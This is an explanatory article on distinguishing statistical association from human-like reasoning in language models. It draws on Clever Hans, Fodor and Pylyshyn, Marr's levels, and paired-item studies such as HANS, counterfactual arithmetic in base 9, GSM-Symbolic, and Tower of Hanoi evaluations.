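# Statistical Association and Human Reasoning in AI Systems: How to Tell What a Model Computes

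## Association, inference and what a neural network learns

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit the regularities in a body of data. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their training from predicting text, yet their answers to problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday causation often look as if a person had reasoned them out. A correct answer is weak evidence that a model reached it the way a person would, because different methods can produce the same answer. Psychologists learned this from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from the people watching him.

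Clever Hans was a horse whose owner, a mathematics teacher called Wilhelm von Osten, showed him to crowds around Germany in the early 1900s. Von Osten would ask for a sum or a date, and Hans would tap out the answer with a forefoot. In September 1904, a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf correctly concluded that nobody was playing tricks. Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* (1907) on experiments in which the investigators changed one condition at a time. For the arithmetic tests, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. He got 3 of 31 sums right. When they repeated each test immediately, knowing the answer themselves, he got 29 of 31. Hans also had to see the questioner. In trials with large blinders, he was right 89% of the time when the questioner was in view and 6% of the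 time when the questioner was out of view.

An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how easily such a test goes wrong. In more than a third of those trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked, and he answered correctly in 72% of these uncertain cases. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see, which made it seem that the horse hardly needed sight to answer correctly.

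The cue was the movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the count reached the number they were waiting for, their heads jerked up slightly, unnoticed by onlookers, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by controlling the cue himself. He told Hans to add 3 and 4, stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. Twenty-six such trials gave similar results. The head movement was a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. Neural networks also learn shortcuts, and experimenters detect them much as Pfungst did.

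### Learning by prediction

David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, describes training to Yascha Mounk, in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, as strengthening a network's connections when it gets an answer right and weakening them when it gets one wrong, billions of times over. For a language model the answer is the next token, a word or a piece of a word. The model reads some text and produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

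$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The error, which researchers call the loss, is $-\log p$ of the token that actually came next.

Suppose a model has read "the fish swam in the" and must predict the next word, "pond", from a vocabulary of three words. It gives "sky" a probability of 0.5, "lake" 0.3 and "pond" 0.2, for a loss of about 1.61. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, calculates how the loss would change if each weight grew slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the word's probability, minus one if the word is correct, so it is −0.8 for "pond", 0.5 for "sky" and 0.3 for "lake". If a training step subtracted these slopes directly from the logits, the probability of "pond" would rise from 0.20 to about 0.46. Real steps are far smaller, and they change the weights that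 produce the logits. Because many sentences share those weights, a correction for one sentence also shifts the predictions for others. An association is a statistical regularity that a model can use to predict an output.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, and the running total is called the residual stream. Some of these additions come from attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head scores how relevant each earlier position is and uses the scores to take a weighted average of the information there. In "the pond in the garden was full of", a head at the last word can bring forward information about "pond", which raises the logit for "fish".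 Other additions come from neurons, each of which computes a single number from the residual stream at one position. The numbers that all these parts compute while processing an input are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. After the last layer, another set of weights converts the residual stream into logits.

Nobody assigns functions to the attention heads and neurons. Smolensky made this point about much smaller networks in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). The training examples specify the inputs and the target outputs, but not the values of the units in between.

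What do they end up computing? For the first stretch of training there is a fairly exact answer. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, analysed a simplified transformer with attention heads and no neurons, starting from weights near zero. They proved that its weights at first stay close to combinations of three tables that anyone could compute from the training text. One table covers which word directly follows which. Its entry for words $i$ and $j$ is

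$$B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of words in the vocabulary, so the entry is the frequency of the pair minus what that frequency would be if every word were equally likely to come next. Another table covers which words tend to have the same predecessors and can therefore stand in for one another. The remaining one covers which words tend to turn up anywhere earlier in the same passage. In a collection of simple children's stories, "red" goes with "truck" in the table of neighbours, and "fish" goes with "pond" in the table of contexts.

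Im and colleagues then trained a three-layer model on those stories. After 100 passes through the data, its weights still resembled the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. The model was still a poor predictor at that point. Its loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing blindly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing among about 210. In Pythia-1.4B, an open language model of ordinary design, the match was strong early in training and then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. Im and colleagues describe this as a drift towards richer knowledge "beyond association". The measurement shows only that the weights moved away from these particular tables. Either inference or more elaborate association could have replaced them, and we can't tell which from the training procedure.

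### Inference and the structure of a problem

Inference moves from premises to a conclusion based on the structure of a problem, regardless of what fills the roles in that structure. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn give an example in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain that the conclusion follows because "slower than" is the same relation in both premises and is transitive. The inference would work equally well with made-up animals. A system with only associations could reach the same conclusion without using the premises, since nearly everything written about turtles and Ferraris suggests that turtles are slower. Telling inference from association requires a problem where they give different answers, such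 as one that stipulates that Ferraris are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than turtles.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units with weighted connections between them. Their argument starts from systematicity, their term for the fact that mental abilities come in related clusters. A tourist can memorise one line of a phrase book without knowing how to say anything else, but any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". The obvious explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements.

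In a connectionist network, one unit might stand for "P and Q and R" and another for "P and Q". Someone could connect the first unit to the unit for P, so that the network infers P from the longer statement, and leave the second unconnected. The architecture allows this because the units share no parts, even though their labels do. So a network may happen to be systematic, but being a network does not explain why it is. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that minds are always systematic, and conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts, even if it runs on one at the level of nerve cells. They add that even if thoughts were structured, association could not use that structure, because it only adjusts the probabilities of passing from one mental state to another to match regularities in experience.

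Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument assumes connectionists had rejected structured representation, when several of them had been trying to build it. That seems right, and it applies with more force to a transformer, which builds its representation of a sentence out of separate tokens and has no single unit for "John loves the girl". But the original challenge has a second part, which McLaughlin sets out in *Systematicity redux*. If a network explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, with parts and rules for combining them, it is no longer an alternative to one. Many designers tried to meet the challenge, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged that it was generally unclear whether their models did. The dilemma is a problem for connectionism as a rival theory of mind, but much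 less of one for somebody who wants to know how a particular trained model works, since "it implements structured inference" would be a good finding.

In 1986, David Rumelhart and his colleagues accepted that neural networks like theirs settle into patterns and do not apply logical operations, and they asked how creatures built that way could do logic. Their answer was roughly that people write a problem down and solve it in steps. Few people can look at 343 × 822 and see the product, but people can learn to write one number under the other and see that a 6 goes below the 3 and the 2. Writing the 6 changes what is on the page, and the changed page prompts the next step, so a hard problem becomes a series of easy pattern completions. With practice, people do the writing in their heads. Syllogisms work the same way. Given that all A are B and no C are B, you can draw a circle for A inside a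 circle for B, draw a circle for C outside both, and see that no A are C.

If Rumelhart and his colleagues are right, a chain of pattern completions can be a piece of reasoning, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two produced an answer. A language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering resembles what they describe, at least from the outside. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly reply that a system able to put the right digit under any pair of digits, in any column, is already treating digits as fillers of roles. Smolensky took a position between them. He held that parallel numerical processing underlies memory and language, and that rules applied one after another describe the same processing at a higher level.

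### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Causal questions depend on structure too. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts them into three kinds by what is needed to answer them. Questions of association are about what you can learn about $y$ from seeing $x$, written $P(y \mid x)$. Questions of intervention are about what happens to $y$ if somebody sets $x$, which Pearl writes $P(y \mid do(x))$. Counterfactual questions are about how a case that has already happened would have gone had $x$ been different.

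At von Osten's exhibitions, a request for 3 + 4 was associated with seven taps from Hans. Pfungst intervened by staying bent over until the count of fourteen. A counterfactual question is whether Hans, on an afternoon when he did tap seven, would have stopped there if the questioner had kept his head down. He would not have, but knowing this requires knowing how the questioner's head movements controlled the tapping. Pearl's central point is that data from one level do not settle questions at the next without further assumptions. The exhibition record, for example, would have been the same whether Hans could add or was watching the questioner's head.

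A language model learns from text written by people, which includes descriptions of experiments and of what would have happened under other circumstances. It can learn which words usually follow "if the patient stops taking the drug" the same way it learns any other pattern, so it can answer many questions about interventions correctly by association alone. The same levels apply to research on the model. Noticing that an activation goes along with a certain answer is association, while changing the activation to see whether the answer changes is intervention, which supports a stronger conclusion.

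### People are not a clean standard

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards might show E, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which ones you have to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or just E, and usually fewer than one in ten get it right. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox tried a rule about drinking age, with a drink on one side of each card and an age on the other, and roughly three quarters of their participants solved it. The logical form looks identical, but some psychologists argue that the puzzles differ in more than content, because catching people who break a rule is a different task from testing whether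 a rule is true.

People show a similar weakness with syllogisms, which psychologists call belief bias. They tend to accept the argument "all fish can swim; salmon can swim; so salmon are fish", even though it is invalid. Replacing the salmon with otters makes the error obvious. When Jonathan Evans and his colleagues tested this in 1983, people accepted about 70% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and about 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Wason's cards and belief bias both involve content effects, in which answers change with a problem's subject matter even though its structure stays the same. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that language models show the same kind of bias when they judge arguments. So if a model's answers shift with the subject matter, it may be falling short of logic, but that doesn't show that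 it works differently from a person.

Wason's card task is also a problem for Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that people who can draw one inference can generally draw others of the same logical type. The usual defence is to distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the observed behaviour. Someone who knows how to multiply can still drop a digit when tired. Models can also perform below their competence. Ku and colleagues describe a study of gambles in which language models chose almost completely rationally when they wrote out their reasoning first. When they did not, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. Testing the models only without written reasoning would have underestimated their ability.

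The distinction between competence and performance can excuse any failure if nobody checks how it is used. Anyone who credits a model with a hidden competence should be able to name the obstacle, and removing that obstacle should reveal the ability. Good performance can also be mistaken for competence. Hans performed excellently in arithmetic but had no competence in it, as investigators discovered when they removed something that was helping him.

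### Same answers, same errors, same computation

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to study any system that processes information. The computational level concerns which problem the system solves and what counts as a correct solution. Ku and colleagues repeat Marr's example of a cash register. By the rules of arithmetic, its total should not depend on the order in which the shopper unloads the basket. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that produce the solution. A register might add decimal digits column by column and carry, or it might convert the numbers to binary first. The implementation level concerns the physical realisation, such as gears or transistors. One algorithm can have many implementations. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the examples of Python code on a laptop and a person sorting index cards by hand.

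"Algorithm" can refer either to the procedure that trains a neural network or to the procedure that the trained network runs on each input. Hamrick and Mohamed brought Marr's scheme to machine learning in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that in one of their cases the algorithmic level was the training procedure. Although gradient descent on next-token prediction is a way of learning associations, it does not follow that the finished model only associates. Training selects for weights that predict well, and if some of the text is arithmetic, weights that carry out addition predict it well.

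*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) makes a similar mistake. It treats a language model as a Markov kernel, a fixed mapping from each context to probabilities for the next token, and argues that reasoning-like output reflects statistical regularities in that mapping rather than an explicit logical mechanism. The paper is right that such a mapping doesn't guarantee logical consistency. But a program that proved theorems by explicit rules and printed them one token at a time would also define a mapping from contexts to next tokens. The Markov kernel description is at the computational level, so it doesn't settle the disputed question of how the system computes the mapping.

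Once we separate the levels, "the model reasons like a person" splits into claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the model and the person give the same answers. This claim is at the computational level, and behavioural tests can support it if they include problems on which rival methods would disagree. Even at this level, a language model could be described as solving either the problem the user set or the problem of predicting likely text. The two problems have the same solution as long as the likely text is also the right answer.

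A stronger claim is that the two make the same errors. Psychologists have long inferred algorithms from error patterns and response times, because almost any sound method gives 7 for 3 + 4, while a particular wrong answer tends to fit only a few methods. Shared errors are still indirect evidence. Hans sometimes tapped one too many or one too few, and sometimes drew back his hoof as if correcting himself. Pfungst traced each of these errors to the moment when the questioner's head came up, though spectators thought Hans had miscounted.

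The strongest claim is that model and person perform the same computation, meaning that they form the same intermediate results and that those results affect the answer in the same way. This is a claim about the algorithm, so it can be true even though one runs on silicon and the other on nerve cells. Behaviour can count for or against it, but the direct evidence comes from inside the network. Bau, talking to Mounk, divides the search for that evidence into two questions: what information do the activations contain, and which of it does the network use? Ku and colleagues insist that finding information in the activations cannot show whether the network uses it, and that showing this requires an intervention.

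Someone who adds 47 and 28 in columns gets 15 from the units, writes 5 and carries 1, for a total of 75. If a model does the same, some part of its activations should hold the carry, and deleting it should change the answer to 65. Many people, however, would add 50 and 28 and then subtract 3, which doesn't involve that carry. Anyone who claims that a model adds as people do therefore has to specify which people, and needs evidence about how they add as well as how the model does.

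## Testing whether a model follows a rule or a shortcut

Pfungst showed that Clever Hans was relying on a cue by setting up trials in which the cue didn't match the right answer. Researchers test neural networks for shortcuts in much the same way. They need only the model's answers, so the method works even on commercial models whose weights are secret.

Shortcut learning is common because gradient descent uses any regularity that lowers the loss. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) cites an image network that labeled a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars in its training pictures appeared with people but not with monkeys. In medical imaging, the shortcut can be a hospital's marking on the scan.

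Suppose a question has two possible answers and a cue points to the right one 90% of the time. A network that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A network that looks only at the cue, and gives the cue's answer a probability of 0.9, has a loss of 0.33, less than half as much. Learning the real rule could remove the rest, but the only evidence for it comes from the one example in ten where the cue is wrong, and the network can also memorise those examples or find a second cue that fits them.

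### Building the test

Researchers can first write down the rule precisely enough for a program to apply it. They can then list the cues that tend to go with the right answer and count how often each one does so in the training data, or in similar data if the developer keeps the training data secret. Next, they can build pairs of items that differ as little as possible, so that the cue and the rule agree on one item and disagree on the other. Finally, they can score the model separately on the items where the two agree and the items where they disagree.

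If the cue agrees with the right answer on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no items, a model that uses only the cue scores 90%. A model that applies the rule but makes a random error on one item in ten also scores 90%. Scoring the two groups of items separately distinguishes the models. The first model gets 100% on the 900 items where the cue is right and 0% on the other 100, while the second gets about 90% on both. On a balanced set, where the cue and the rule disagree on half of the items, the first model drops to 50% and the second stays at 90%.

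A model that guesses also gets 50% on the balanced set, but it gets 50% in each group. Scores far below chance are therefore especially informative. A model that gets 0% on a hundred yes-or-no questions must be using a method that reliably gives the wrong answer, because guessing would get about half of them right.

Researchers have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as contamination, before blaming the cue for a low score. Contamination means that the training data contained the test items or close copies of them. It inflates the scores on familiar items, so new items look harder than they are. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible example from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, but models did worse, perhaps because the 2024 questions had leaked into their training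 data.

The altered items may also be harder. Giving both versions to people is a good check, although an item can be hard for a model and easy for a person. A model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program rejects, or it may misread an unusual instruction. A separate, very easy question about the instruction helps detect misreading.

### HANS: word overlap instead of meaning

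The best-known test of this kind is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues built to study natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words. A model that predicts that one sentence follows from another whenever the other contains all its words will get the first case right and the second wrong.

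Training on MNLI, the standard training set, encourages this shortcut because word overlap usually gives the right answer there. The cue applies to 2,419 of the 392,702 sentence pairs and is right for 2,158 of them, or 89%. A model may not learn the rule even from the other 261, because in 133 of them the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model can handle those with another shortcut about negation.

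HANS also covers two narrower versions of the cue. One is that a sentence implies any unbroken run of words inside it, but "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced". The other is that a sentence implies any complete phrase or clause inside it, but "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept". For each of the three versions, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the cue gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in total, using nouns and verbs that combine plausibly so that a model could not reject a sentence just for being odd.

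They then tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, an early transformer that was among the best at the time. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, all four models scored almost perfectly when the right answer was yes, and mostly below 10% when it was no. BERT scored 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". These results are very close to those of the cue user in the example above.

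The difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain why the models' errors were all on one side. Ninety-five crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of the sentences, which is worse than people do on MNLI, and three linguists averaged 97%. Difficulty lowered the crowd workers' scores about equally whether the correct answer was yes (75%) or no (77%).

McCoy and colleagues attributed the models' poor results on HANS mostly to the training data. Other research had shown that BERT's representations distinguish subjects from objects, so BERT probably had the information it needed. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, increasing its size by about 8%, the same architectures did very well on HANS, except for one that could not use word order.

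### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Whereas HANS varies the items within a task, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, varied the task's rules. They took eleven tasks that language models did well and changed a condition that people normally assume, such as the number base in arithmetic, the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess, or the direction of north on a map.

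Addition in base 9 can help show whether a model has learned column addition or just base-10 sums. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries at nine. To add 47 and 28, you add 7 and 8 to get fifteen, which is one nine and six left over, so you write 6, carry 1 and get 76. In base 10 the answer is 75. A model that has learned column addition only needs to carry at nine instead of ten, whereas a model that has learned base-10 sums will tend to answer 75. About a quarter of two-digit sums in base 9 need no carry and have the same answer in both bases, so only the rest can distinguish the two methods.

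GPT-4, prompted to think step by step, got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. The gap was wider for four-digit sums, at 83.4% and 14.6%. Wu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had understood the instruction by asking which number follows a given number in base 9, and it was right 90% of the time.

Wu and colleagues concede that base 9 may be harder in itself, since its sums have more digits on average. Their results for other bases count against this as the main explanation. GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16, which programmers use routinely, but only 56.5% in base 11, which almost nobody uses, even though base 16 needs six extra digits written as letters and base 11 needs one. The scores tracked how common a base is in text more closely than how awkward it is.

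The map task supports the same conclusion. When the map was rotated 180 degrees, GPT-4's accuracy at placing objects fell from 98% to 9%, even though it correctly reported where each direction now pointed. The accuracy of PaLM-2, a Google model that did worse than GPT-4 on most of the tasks, rose from 84% to 91%. If the rotated map were much harder to use, PaLM-2's accuracy should have fallen too.

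After 16 worked examples in the prompt, however, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose to 88.4%, which it could not have reached by reciting memorised base-10 sums alone. Models that did better under the normal rules also tended to do better under the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that one model can both reason and recite, which seems right. A drop in accuracy therefore measures how much a model relies on the familiar case. In their logic task, premises that contradict common sense lowered GPT-4's score from 98.8% to 82.7%, a content effect that people also show. Wu and colleagues did not test people on any of the tasks, but they expect that people would adapt given enough time.

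### Word problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems so popular that its test questions may well be in many models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of those questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra clauses that change the calculation, and versions with a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

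In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The irrelevant clause is that five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but Meta's Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The possible shortcut here is to use every number in the question, which works on most school problems because their writers leave out information pupils don't need.

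The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

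Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason formally. The drop in scores on questions with new names and numbers is the weakest evidence for this. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell by 5.9 points, but its original score comes from only 100 questions. The usual formula, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ with $p = 0.88$ and $n = 100$, gives a standard error of 3.2 points, so the original score alone is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Position* that such error bars are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

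Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova and two co-authors objected that both sets of questions are samples, and that several of the reported differences are not significant once the analysis accounts for this. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but reject the assumptions. They argue that a pupil who really understands a question will get it right whatever name the person in it has. If a model solved the original question, its probability of solving a renamed copy should therefore be 1, but Gemma 2 9B's was lower.

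This test is better than comparing averages because it compares two answers to the same question. But random slips would also make a model inconsistent, even if it used no shortcut. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe people almost never slip on questions this simple, but they did not measure how often people do.

They also report that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on the new versions. These results aren't independent evidence of contamination, because all 25 models answered the same 100 questions. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, every model would score lower on the new versions. The new versions do have more three-digit answers. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over a solution with four calculations, that difference would account for about 2 points of its 8-point drop. Contamination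 or chance could explain the rest.

The fall from 94.9% to 63.1% when irrelevant clauses were added is too large to be random variation. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question first did not generally help. But some of these questions are less clear than the one about kiwis. In one, a café customer buys ten loaves and ten muffins, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. A reader could reasonably assume that the donation affects the answer. HANS had human scores to settle this sort of doubt, but Mirzadeh and colleagues collected none. Other errors are plain misreadings. For example, o1-preview cut a shopping bill by 10% because prices had been 10% lower the year before, although the question gave current prices.

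### Puzzles that get longer

Some of the same Apple researchers later tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of steps before they answer. Shojaee and colleagues chose four puzzles because they could control the size of each. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of the four, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each size and let it write up to 64,000 tokens.

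Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved the small puzzles, did worse as the puzzles grew, and beyond a certain size solved none. Near that size they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply published the same month, argues that the study mistook a limit on output length for a failure of reasoning. Its human author credits the chatbot Claude Opus with most of the writing. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, twelve disks need some 41,000 tokens and thirteen need 82,000, which is over the limit, so no model could pass with thirteen disks if it had to list every move. This can't explain failures on smaller puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues report that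 accuracy collapsed while the models were well below the limit. The reply explains these failures by arguing that models have some awareness of their limits and may cut a list short because they expect it to be too long.

A simpler problem is that the grading counts an attempt as correct only if every move is legal and the disks end up in the right place. Suppose a model knows the procedure and gets each move right with a probability of 0.999. It will solve seven disks (127 moves) 88% of the time, ten disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time and twelve disks (4,095 moves) 2% of the time. On a graph this looks like a collapse, even though the model uses the same method throughout. Occasional errors would also explain why the algorithm didn't help, since knowing the next move doesn't prevent slips, but they would not explain why the models wrote less.

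*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also calls on researchers to check that their puzzles have solutions. The river-crossing puzzle has pairs of actors and agents, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. For four or more pairs, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three. Mathematicians have long known that a three-person boat cannot get six or more pairs across under this rule, so a score of zero on those puzzles is not evidence about the model's ability.

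Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of crossings this large. But as the reply points out, the length of a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty, because the Tower of Hanoi repeats one short routine while a river crossing takes some searching. Testing models on an unfamiliar puzzle with an easy routine would help to separate these explanations. The study measures how long a procedure a model can carry out without a mistake. It has no items on which a rule and a shortcut give different answers, so it is weak evidence about which one a model uses.

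Both Apple studies tested models that are now well out of date, and researchers were slow to repeat them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* retested 2026 frontier models to correct the record, and reports finding no earlier follow-up that showed the failures had gone. The original results already pointed towards improvement. o1-preview's score barely fell when a problem had two extra clauses, and irrelevant clauses reduced its score by a smaller proportion than any other model's.

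Results on hard mathematics have changed much more. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the Apple team's "accuracy collapse" with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, so these models must do more than repeat solutions they have seen. But a model that can prove a new theorem might still wrongly subtract the small kiwis in a word problem, and the way to check is to run the paired questions on that model.

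### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In 2025 Keyon Vafa and his colleagues tested a model on a case where the rule is famous. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted the next positions almost perfectly. Newton's law gives the gravitational force that keeps a planet in orbit:

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the model had worked out this law in order to predict the orbits, it should be easy to get forces out of it. Vafa and his colleagues fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it a little further on a new task, so that it would output forces instead of positions.

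The forces the model predicted were wrong. Vafa and his colleagues then applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to those predictions. The formula looked nothing like Newton's, and a different sample of solar systems gave a different formula. The model behaved as if it had learned rules of thumb that worked for particular cases, rather than a single, slightly inaccurate law of gravity.

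Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who can continue an ellipse can predict where a planet will be without knowing about forces. Calculating from forces gives the same positions, so accurate predictions of position could not show which method the model used, but asking it about the forces could.

Fine-tuning, though, only shows what a model can easily extend to a new task. A network might represent something equivalent to the force in a form that a little extra training doesn't make use of. The result is therefore good evidence that the model did not generalise the way Newton did, but weaker evidence that it contained nothing like Newton's law.

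### Was the model trying to be right?

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model's wrong answer should not be treated as a failed attempt at the right one. A base model is trained only to predict how a text is likely to continue, and the likely continuation may be wrong. Textbooks, for example, contain deliberate mistakes. Developers usually train a base model further to follow instructions and answer correctly, which turns it into what Chan and colleagues call an instruct model. Without that training, a model might answer a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. A program that reads only the "C" would record an error in reasoning.

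They compare this to judging a tumour classifier on how well it guesses patients' gender. If it guessed less accurately for older patients, this would not show that classifiers trained to recognise gender have the same bias.

Their main example shows how a base model could reach a logically valid conclusion by accident. Researchers have found circuits, connected parts of a model that carry out an identifiable computation, for two simple habits. One is to output whichever name in a passage has not yet been repeated. The other is to repeat whatever came after a word the last time it appeared. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,", these habits produce "Sam made dinner", which is valid. If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, the same habits produce "Ann had lunch", which is a fallacy.

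Chan and colleagues gave 7,600 prompts of each kind to 13 base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Most models completed most prompts as the two habits predict, whether or not the conclusion was valid. Gemma 3 1B often avoided the expected fallacy, but Chan and colleagues found that such exceptions came from other mistakes, such as changing the tense or writing that Ann had dinner.

They conclude that neither the valid conclusions nor the invalid ones are evidence of how well a base model reasons. This is a convincing argument against calling the outputs errors or biases. But whether or not the outputs count as errors, the experiment is informative about how the model produced them. It uses paired items for which a rule and a pattern give different answers, and it scores each group separately. The model's answers followed the pattern rather than the rule, and that finding doesn't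 depend on what the developers trained the model to do.

The objection hardly applies to the HANS models, which had trained on labelled correct answers, or to the models Wu and colleagues used, which follow instructions. It applies more to GSM-Symbolic, which tested both base and instruct models. On problems with two extra clauses, Llama 3 8B scored 12.3% as a base model and 28.3% as an instruct model, but those figures don't show how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from better compliance with instructions.

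Chan and colleagues add that findings about base models may not hold for the instruct models that people use. They did not test their prompts on instruct models, so it remains open whether further training removes the tendency to copy or only hides it. The same caveat applies to the many studies of models' internal circuits that use only base models.

### What a pass leaves open

A model that gets the paired items right did not need the cues that the experimenter tested, but it may have used others. For example, the retrained BERT passed HANS after training on examples of all thirty HANS sentence types, and you could easily conclude that it had learned how sentence structure affects meaning. McCoy and colleagues then repeated the training without some of the types. BERT handled unseen sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably", but it got 0% on passive sentences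 where the right answer was yes, probably because the answer was no in all the added passive sentences it had trained on. It had replaced one shortcut with another, and training on all thirty types would have hidden this.

More tests can rule out more cues, but they can't rule out every cue, and two different methods can give the same answers on every item that anyone thinks to include. A failure can also have more than one explanation. BERT failed on swapped subjects and objects although it could probably tell them apart, and GPT-4 failed at base-9 arithmetic until it had seen some examples. In both cases, the answers alone did not show what the network could compute.

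The models that miscounted Oliver's kiwis also wrote out their working, including the line where they subtracted the five small kiwis. This looks like direct evidence of their method, as long as the written steps actually produced the answer.

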